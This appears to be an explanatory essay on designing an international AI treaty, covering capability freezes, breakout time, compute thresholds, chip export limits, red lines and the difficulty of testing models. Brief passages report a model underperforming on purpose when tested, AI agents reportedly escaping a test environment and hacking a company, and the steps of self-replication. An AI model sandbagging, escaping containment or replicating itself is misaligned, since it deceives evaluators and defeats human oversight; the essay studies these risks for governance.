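The status quo attracts people, as in Schelling's puzzle with the marked and blank sheets of paper, partly because they don't have to calculate it. A freeze would also let hospitals and businesses keep the systems they rely on and let AI companies keep selling them, so it would have fewer immediate losers than an agreement that withdraws existing models.

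However, the present frontier is hard to see. Companies use models internally before they release them, so their rivals may not know what the most capable existing system can do. Engineers can also make a frozen model more useful by giving it better tools or more computing power for each question. Two governments might therefore agree to stop at the present frontier and later find that they meant different things by it.

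A freeze could also hold each developer at its current level, or it could let laggards catch up with the leader before they stop. Holding each developer in place would preserve the leaders' advantage, which on most measures would favour the United States and require China to accept a permanent second place. Letting laggards catch up would benefit China and end the United States' lead. Somebody would then have to measure when the laggards had caught up, and a country still allowed to train more capable models would have a good excuse for activity that might carry it past the limit.

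The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for a freeze that favours the leaders. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Nearly every state eventually joined on these terms. India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three built nuclear weapons.

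China would be harder to leave out of an AI freeze than India was to leave out of that treaty, because it is the country most likely to overtake the United States if it continues alone. It could therefore demand a lot in return for joining, such as access to American models or chips, or the right to catch up. Laggards could also speed up if they expect a freeze, particularly if negotiators announce the starting date in advance. During the freeze, they could still narrow the gap through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can take much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a ban on very large training runs might not prevent it.

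A freeze also leaves the world as close to the danger as it is on the day the freeze starts. Scher thought in 2025 that a treaty could leave existing models in use because, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous one. He added that once somebody had, the line would have to be drawn elsewhere. Even if today's models are safe in themselves, a freeze may set the line too high if a violator could get from them to a dangerous model before anyone could respond.

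### A margin measured in time

Governments can deal with this by asking how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. Arms controllers call this the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough nuclear material for one bomb. Before the agreement, Iran needed only a few months. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew 2019) explains that the year was meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran abandoned its commitments. Negotiators considered a year reasonable but believed a shorter time could also be enough.

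Iran promised, among other things, not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to limit its centrifuges. Experts had worked out that these limits together would keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, though Iran did not promise to maintain that margin. Inspectors could therefore check compliance by weighing uranium and counting centrifuges, without agreeing on how long a bomb would take.

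The United States left the agreement in May 2018. A year later, after Iran announced it would exceed some of the limits, the Trump administration appeared to be turning the one-year margin into a red line. Brewer and Nephew thought this was dangerous because estimates of breakout time depend on many assumptions, and even American allies had differed over them during the negotiations. Iran and the United States were therefore unlikely to agree on when Iran had crossed the line, and either could misjudge what the other would do. They also thought the red line drew attention to the wrong danger, because Iran was more likely to build a bomb at secret sites than at the ones inspectors were watching.

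A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, would apply the same standard to AI. It would keep permitted AI at least two to three years away from being able to carry out attacks with biological weapons and from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems without human work. Regulators could lengthen this margin mainly by lowering the permitted level of capability or by limiting how many chips any one organisation holds. The chip limit would slow a violator's progress from any starting level.

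Its author believed that full recursive self-improvement was then only one to two years away. A margin of two to three years would therefore require governments to go back to less capable models, and the proposal suggests destroying the weights of the most capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6. This would be far more costly than a freeze, and its effect would be limited because many people already have copies of open-weight models. By the proposal's estimate, the best of these were only six to eight months behind the leading private models.

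### Why AI shortens its own margin

If each new model speeds up work on the next one, the margin in time shrinks faster than the remaining distance to the dangerous level. Suppose the speed of AI research doubles with every fifth of the way to that level. If developers take 12 months to get from 60% of the way to 80%, they need only six for the last fifth. A line at 60% then leaves a margin of 18 months, and a line at 80% leaves six. At a constant speed, the margins would be 24 and 12 months.

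The last stages of uranium enrichment also go quickly. Uranium therefore differs less from AI than the September proposal suggests, which bases the contrast on every pound taking the same amount of work to enrich. The larger difference is that physicists can calculate how quickly enrichment will go. For AI, the margin depends on an estimate of how much existing models speed up research, and an error in that estimate makes the margin wrong too. In the example above, if speed quadrupled over the last fifth instead of doubling, the line at 80% would leave three months instead of six.

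The proposal allows for errors of this size. Its author would rather aim for a margin of three years and risk getting one than aim for one year and risk getting four months, which means the true margin could be a third of the estimate. At that ratio, the lower target of two years might leave only eight months, less than the year the author thinks governments need to respond. Secret research could shorten the margin further while the agreement is in force. If someone leaked a more efficient way to train models, the proposal would have regulators consider lowering the permitted level again and ordering companies to destroy models that had been legal until then.

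### Estimates as boundaries

A breakout time also lacks most of what makes an option focal. Three years is no more obvious than two, and the author concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. One year might be more focal, because the Iran agreement used it and many institutions plan by the year.

Governments would also have trouble enforcing whichever figure they chose. Suppose a treaty requires a margin of 24 months, and a company trains a model that American analysts think would leave 23 months and Chinese analysts think would leave 26. Each government has to guess what the other has concluded before deciding whether to act, so it faces the same difficulty as the states estimating civilian deaths near a limit of 1%. Each also has reason to prefer the estimate that spares its own companies. An international body could publish a single estimate, but it would rest on judgments about research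 that nobody has done yet. A government that disliked the result could dispute those judgments much more easily than the weight of a uranium stockpile.

Governments can avoid some of this trouble by using breakout time only while they negotiate, as the parties to the Iran agreement did. They would argue once about how much time they need, then write limits on things that inspectors can count. They could still be wrong about the margin and would have to revise the limits as they learned more, but meanwhile each could tell whether the other was keeping the agreement. Chips and training compute are the nearest equivalents in AI to Iran's centrifuges and uranium.

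## Limits on computing power

Training compute has to be calculated, unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh. The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and by how many operations per second each actually carried out. For a language model, the architecture-based method estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training, and then by six, because each token takes about six operations per parameter.

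The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to estimate its training compute in two ways. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each chip carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about a fifth. But V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, most of which it doesn't use for any given token. An official who used that figure would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that V3 had passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

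A treaty would have to settle in advance how to count operations. The most detailed attempt so far is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It counts operations both as the chips performed them and as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, and uses the higher figure, so a developer cannot lower the total by changing the precision of the arithmetic. It also counts later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data).

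Drafters like to set limits on computing power mainly because developers know how much a training run will use before they start it. A company that rents 10,000 chips for a month cannot get much beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever it trains, and inspectors can count the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer limits on computing power to tests of what a model can do, because tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before training it.

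Limits on compute restrict projects by their size, and some large projects are harmless. The MIRI draft therefore lets its technical body make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. Each exception raises questions about where to draw the line, which the rule of "no gas" avoided.

### Where the numbers came from

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that exposes developers above some value to more scrutiny than those below it. The thresholds now in law all work this way, and none of them bans anything.

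| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | In force |
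| EU guidelines (2025) | 10²³ | Indication that a model is general-purpose | In use |

When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, then probably the largest model, so the reporting requirement applied to no known system. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵, which GPT-4's estimated compute exceeded.

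The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. At six operations per parameter per token, that means about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's experts looked at eight models, which had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that companies should find the criterion fairly easy to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

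New York and the European Union both amended their AI laws in 2026, but neither changed its main computing threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, with a separate test for distilled models that cost at least $5 million. An amendment signed on March 27, 2026, replaced these tests with California's definition of a frontier model. The EU amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the EU threshold in force.

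The MIRI draft would go much further, banning any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. That limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3 and 50 to 100 other models that existed in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and wanted to leave a margin for algorithms to improve. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its parties already had, and required them to scrap dozens of large warships.

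The draft sets its lower limit at 10²² FLOP with hobbyists in mind. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week at full speed to reach that limit, so nobody is likely to cross it by accident. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are freely available and nobody can recall them, but governments could still stop people from improving them much. The draft describes all its numbers as guesses.

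Koopmanschap and Barten also compared the thresholds in the eight proposals they reviewed. Four deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold unspecified. The other four specify one: the MIRI draft, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Three of these also limit the speed of a group of chips.

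| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on speeds above (FLOP a second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

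The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. In 2025, the lowest would have forced developers to train with less computing power than they had already used, while the highest would have let the leading developers keep using more for a while. The two proposals that set the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP differ in practice because they have different speed limits. At Aguirre's maximum speed, a developer could reach that threshold in about four months. At the maximum in *A Narrow Path*, it would take more than three years, so the speed limit would usually constrain a developer before the threshold did.

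### "Why not ten times more?"

The numbers in these tables are arbitrary, in that nothing about computers singles them out and no physical change happens at 10²⁶. But Schelling argued that precedent can make an arbitrary line stick, and lawmakers have borrowed from one another. The executive order covered models trained with more than "10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", and the same phrase appears in California's law and then in New York's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers in Albany replaced much of their own text with California's. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that more states will adopt these laws wholesale. The number remains in state law even though the executive order has ended and the president has changed.

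New York had other reasons to copy the 10²⁶ threshold. Companies dislike following different rules in each state, and federal officials were threatening to override burdensome state laws on AI. These pressures favour whichever number came first, so New York's choice strengthens 10²⁶ as a precedent but is not evidence that anyone finds it a natural place to stop.

Europe's record is less encouraging. The Commission's draft guidelines set the criterion for a general-purpose model at 10²² FLOP, and the final version raised it tenfold to 10²³, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is under similar pressure. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). As of April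 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), suggest moving the European threshold to 10²⁶, which would match the American laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) already describes 10²⁶ as a standard for extra scrutiny, though it expects the figure to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

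Powers of ten appear to be focal as a group, and nobody in these debates proposes 4 × 10²⁵. But there are several powers of ten to choose from, as in Schelling's puzzle about naming a sum of money. The strongest candidate is 10²⁶, but only as the threshold above which developers must report their work to the authorities. Reporting is a small burden for a large company, so it has little reason to fight over the figure. A ban at 10²⁶, however, would decide who may build the next generation of models, and in laboratory experiments a prominent label was much less effective at helping players coordinate when one of them had more to lose. The four proposals that include a ban have not converged on 10²⁶ or any other figure. All the legal texts are American or European, so a Chinese delegation might see 10²⁶ as an American figure.

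### How fast a fixed limit drifts

Suppose that negotiators ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP because they think a model trained with that much would be dangerous. If better algorithms and data cut the amount needed by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it is

10²⁵ / *r*ᵗ,

and it has fallen tenfold after log 10 / log *r* years.

Scher and colleagues use a yearly factor of three, based on a 2024 study of language models. In that study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 1.8 to 5.3. The table adds a factor of six, slightly above that range. Its last column shows how long 16 H100 chips would take, five years from now, to train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations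 a second. Sixteen is the largest number of H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly improvement | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years | Compute needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.5 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.4 days |

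After three years, the slow and fast estimates differ by a factor of 37, so a schedule of reductions written into a treaty could be much too fast or much too slow. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which need not improve at the same rate as the ability to design a pathogen or evade human control.

Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Scher and colleagues worry more about such leaps than about steady improvement, which would give governments plenty of warning that the limit was failing.

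Meanwhile, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computing used for the largest models doubles about every six months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in 20 months. This explains why people who agree that Europe's threshold is out of date disagree about whether to raise or lower it. A regulator who wants to supervise only the few largest developers has to keep raising it, because more companies pass it each year, while a government that wants to hold AI below a certain level of capability has to keep lowering it.

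### What the count leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may need only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. Neither the European nor the American threshold attaches any duty to computing done after training.

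Using a model this way makes each answer more expensive, which would matter much less to a terrorist who needs one good answer than to a company serving millions of customers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 37 billion parameters needs roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 10,000 tokens. At the speed assumed above, a hundred such attempts would take the equivalent of about three minutes on one chip. Scher and colleagues accept that once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous when run for long enough, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and that this would be more intrusive.

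Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the successful attempts, makes it unclear which computation counts as training. Suppose a developer has a model make ten attempts of equal length at each task and trains it on the best one. The training takes six operations per parameter for each token in the best attempt, and generating all ten attempts takes another 20, so counting the practice raises the total from 6 to 26. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but does not mention the practice attempts, so two honest inspectors could reach totals that differ by a factor of more than four.

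Distillation is a more direct way around compute thresholds. Training a ten-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $125,000, excluding the price of the answers, so it would probably have fallen below even New York's abandoned $5 million threshold. The MIRI draft would also permit such a run, but developers would have to submit the training data to inspectors beforehand, as they would for any run above 10²² FLOP.

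Several companies can also split the training between them. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Three companies could each add 30% in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them exceeding that threshold. The New York and California laws count later training together with the original run, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. This closes the gap if each company knows how much compute the previous ones used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no government with an independent way to check reported figures, so regulators mostly have to trust what developers tell them.

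### Earlier limits on computers and chips

American officials have used numerical limits to control computer exports for decades. They used to measure a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1994 they had raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. The government raised this limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, when it reached 190,000.

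That is a 27-fold increase in six years, somewhat faster than ordinary computers were improving. Manufacturers argued that without the increases they would soon need licences for mass-market machines. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough for the government to class it as a weapon. Congress's auditors called the control system ineffective in 2000, partly because a buyer could link many smaller computers together. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

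The officials kept raising the limit for reasons that would not apply to an AI treaty. They wanted to preserve an American lead without hurting American sales, and a fixed limit achieved neither goal once foreign firms sold similar machines. But companies also pressed for higher limits in the 1990s, and similar companies today would probably resist every cut in a cap on training compute.

A different problem with limits on chips is that manufacturers can redesign their chips to fall below them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which was essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the connections of its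 faster H100 to make the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

In October 2023 the US government dropped its limit on the speed of connections between chips and tightened its limits on processing power. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing score of 2,368 was just under a new limit of 2,400. The H20 was much slower than an H100 at training models but had more memory, which made it useful for running them. The government began requiring licences to export the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

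Nvidia broke no rule by doing this. The limits still put China at some disadvantage, because Nvidia's customers there would have bought faster chips if they could. Designers aim at any published limit. After the Washington Naval Treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, all the major navies started building cruisers of about that size. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect developers to build right up to the permitted maximum and should set it with that in mind.

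A limit can be harder to design around if exceeding any one of several measures triggers it. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing just one. The 2023 order had the same weakness because it covered only clusters that both exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast networking. The MIRI draft instead covers any group of chips that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Under the speed test alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without being monitored, but the memory test reduces that number to 13.

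### Keeping a limit useful

The simplest answer to better algorithms is to lower the cap as they improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking the improvement with a broad set of tests. Whenever a model matches an earlier one with less computing, experts would reduce the limit accordingly. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The cap would lose the advantage of being a round number, and each revision would give both governments an opening to bargain again. Cutting it tenfold every two years or so would keep the numbers round, but developers' effective compute could grow up to nine- or tenfold before each cut.

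A falling cap also eventually becomes hard to enforce. If the cap were divided by three each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years, and if it were divided by six, after 2.6 years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then break the ban in a couple of weeks, so governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving this quickly, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those.

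A second approach limits the hardware that anyone may hold or run together. This covers training, reinforcement learning and long reasoning alike, since all need chips. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* equals about 10,000 H100s working at full speed, and Aguirre's equals about 100,000. Elon Musk's company xAI already had that many in one data centre in 2024, so owners would have to break up or slow down some existing sites. Such a limit delays a violator, as a limit on centrifuges does, but a given number of chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

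The MIRI draft would also restrict work on algorithms, prohibiting research that makes general AI more capable or that would undermine verification. It describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea but says there is no alternative. Its concern is both steady progress and the chance that somebody might find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than current methods, which no cap on compute would stop. If a research ban cut the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1.

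Governments would find such a ban hard to check, for the reasons that apply to all algorithm research. According to the draft, it helps somewhat that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, since inspectors could interview them. The draft also restricts developers training above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques. An inspector then needs to check only whether a method is on the list, not how much it improves a model. Below 10²² FLOP nobody would inspect the code, so a researcher could still test a new idea on a small model.

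## Limits on what AI systems can do

A cap on computing power restricts many harmless projects and can miss a dangerous one that needs few chips. Governments could instead forbid dangerous abilities, however a developer produces them. Researchers mostly worry about AI systems that could help people make mass-casualty weapons, copy themselves to other computers without permission, carry out large cyberattacks, escape human control, or improve themselves recursively. Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on abilities would not have to be tightened each time algorithms improved. It would also be easier to defend in public, because more people understand why an AI system shouldn't help someone start a plague than why a training run should stop at 10²⁵ FLOP.

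The drawback of limiting what AI systems can do is that inspectors cannot see an ability the way they can see a data centre. Someone has to test the model, which is possible only after a developer has trained it.

### Two lists of red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. They agreed on five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Noema's *AI Safety Is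 A Global Public Good* reports that at a later meeting in Venice, the group proposed that developers should have to show their own governments that a system would not cross such lines.

A larger campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation. The table compares the campaign's examples of red lines with those in the Beijing statement.

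| Danger | Beijing statement (2024) | Global Call's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | No system may substantially increase anyone's ability to design them | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development |
| Cyberattack | No system may be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | No uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure |
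| Replication and self-improvement | No system may be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | No system may be able to replicate or significantly improve itself without human authorisation |
| Loss of control | No system may unduly increase its own power, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other red lines | No system that humans cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control of it |

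The two lists cover similar dangers but set their limits at different points. Suppose a company builds a system that could cripple a power grid and keeps it in a secure laboratory. The company has crossed the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks, because the system is able to carry one out, but not the line in the Global Call's example, because the company has not released the system.

The Global Call's examples of red lines appear in its answers to common questions, not in the text that people signed, and the campaign does not endorse any particular one. The signatures therefore make it common knowledge that many prominent people want some red line, but not which red line they want.

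### The deadline at the end of 2026

The signed text calls for governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The campaign's own plan for next steps was less ambitious, suggesting that by the end of the year the General Assembly might invite negotiations or a group of willing states might begin them.

Governments entered December without an agreement, although AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the Security Council that week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping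 AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. On November 24 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they do as he asks, they will miss the campaign's deadline by about eleven months.

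Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, went a little further on November 9 by signing President Macron's Paris Call, which commits developers to provide ways of shutting their models down. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helps run the Global Call, complained that the text lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

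Participants in six workshops on AI red lines kept naming the same six kinds of danger, which encourages the campaign's organisers. However, these participants are not a representative sample of governments. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes sharp differences between governments over what makes AI dangerous, particularly between richer and poorer countries.

### Whether these are lines at all

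In an online debate with the organisers, one critic argued that almost none of the Global Call's examples is a red line, which should have a clear trigger for drastic government action. AI models can arguably help with weapons of mass destruction already, and governments already use AI for mass surveillance. On self-replication, models are steadily improving on the relevant tests, and the critic saw no natural threshold. To show how loose the format was, the critic made up a red line against AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population. The critic also expected trouble later, when signatories discovered they had meant different things.

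To replicate on its own, a model would have to obtain a copy of its weights, pay for computers, install itself on them and avoid discovery. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes all four about 6% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, that rises to 41%, and at 90% it rises to 66%. The danger grows quickly, but none of these success rates is the point at which the model becomes able to replicate.

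Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, and others on his side of the debate accept that grey zones exist but reply that regulators in other industries set limits where there is no natural threshold. A nuclear regulator may require that the chance of a catastrophe stay below one in 10,000 a year, and having a limit matters more than whether it is ten times higher or lower. A technical body could do the same for AI, using evaluations to set the limit and revising it as the science improves.

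A numerical risk limit works well for a single regulator. A nuclear regulator can set the number and enforce it alone, and it can estimate the risk from decades of data on pumps and valves. Two rival governments first have to agree on the number, and each then has to expect the other to act when a model exceeds it. They also have no comparable data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, because nobody does.

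A treaty could set its limit at an event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, instead of at a measured ability. Whether a model has copied itself is a yes-or-no question, but by the time it has, it might be too late to stop the model. Governments could also disagree about whether some events crossed the limit. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents plainly acted by themselves, but under the Beijing statement governments would still have to decide whether the harm was serious enough to count.

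### From a threshold to a test result

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't ask amateurs to make one, so they have to choose substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory methods or the task of growing a harmless microbe. They then have to judge how strongly success on these substitutes indicates that the model would help someone make a weapon. A model that answers the questions well may still be of little use to someone doing the laboratory work.

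Evaluators have to get the model to show what it can do, which they call elicitation. Better software tools, extra training on similar tasks or more attempts can raise its score. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 10% of the time, a laboratory that allows one attempt records a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success records 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the limit is 50%, only the second laboratory finds that the model exceeds it.

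Governments can disagree about the pass mark even when they accept the same data. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London, suggests using uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI help, to measure whether AI makes people better at manipulating others. If a similar study of laboratory work found that 2% of amateurs completed a dangerous procedure without AI and 6% with it, one government could call this a tripling and another an increase of only four percentage points. Both would be right, and a rule against AI that "substantially" helps amateurs would not settle whether the system passed.

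Chance also affects the result when a test has few tasks, as it often will if experts need days to prepare each one. A model that succeeds at 45% of tasks of a given kind in the long run has about a 41% chance of passing a 20-task test with a pass mark of ten. Two laboratories that each set their own 20 tasks would therefore reach different verdicts on the model about 48% of the time. With 200 tasks and a pass mark of 100, that figure falls to about 16%.

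Another difficulty is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. In 2024, Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. To address this, the Beijing statement makes consistent deception about the other red lines a red line too, but a model that successfully deceives its evaluators will appear to have crossed no red lines.

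American and Chinese laboratories could both test a model carefully and still disagree about what it can do. If the model is American, the Chinese laboratory may have only the public version, with safeguards that block dangerous requests, while the American laboratory can test the model without them. The treaty would have to specify which version counts. Each government would also know which choice of tasks and pass mark would favor its own companies.

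An international laboratory could publish one result for both governments to act on, like the shared thermometer in Hoffman and colleagues' example. But if it published its test tasks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and the tasks could give terrorists ideas. If it kept them secret, governments would have to trust results they could not check. A realistic test of cyberattacks would also reveal something about the attacks each country fears. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes an American plan to share testing practices with China, which could be a first step toward a common method.

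### When a company judges its own model

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Several companies now publish such thresholds, and in 2026 some of their models reached them.

Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

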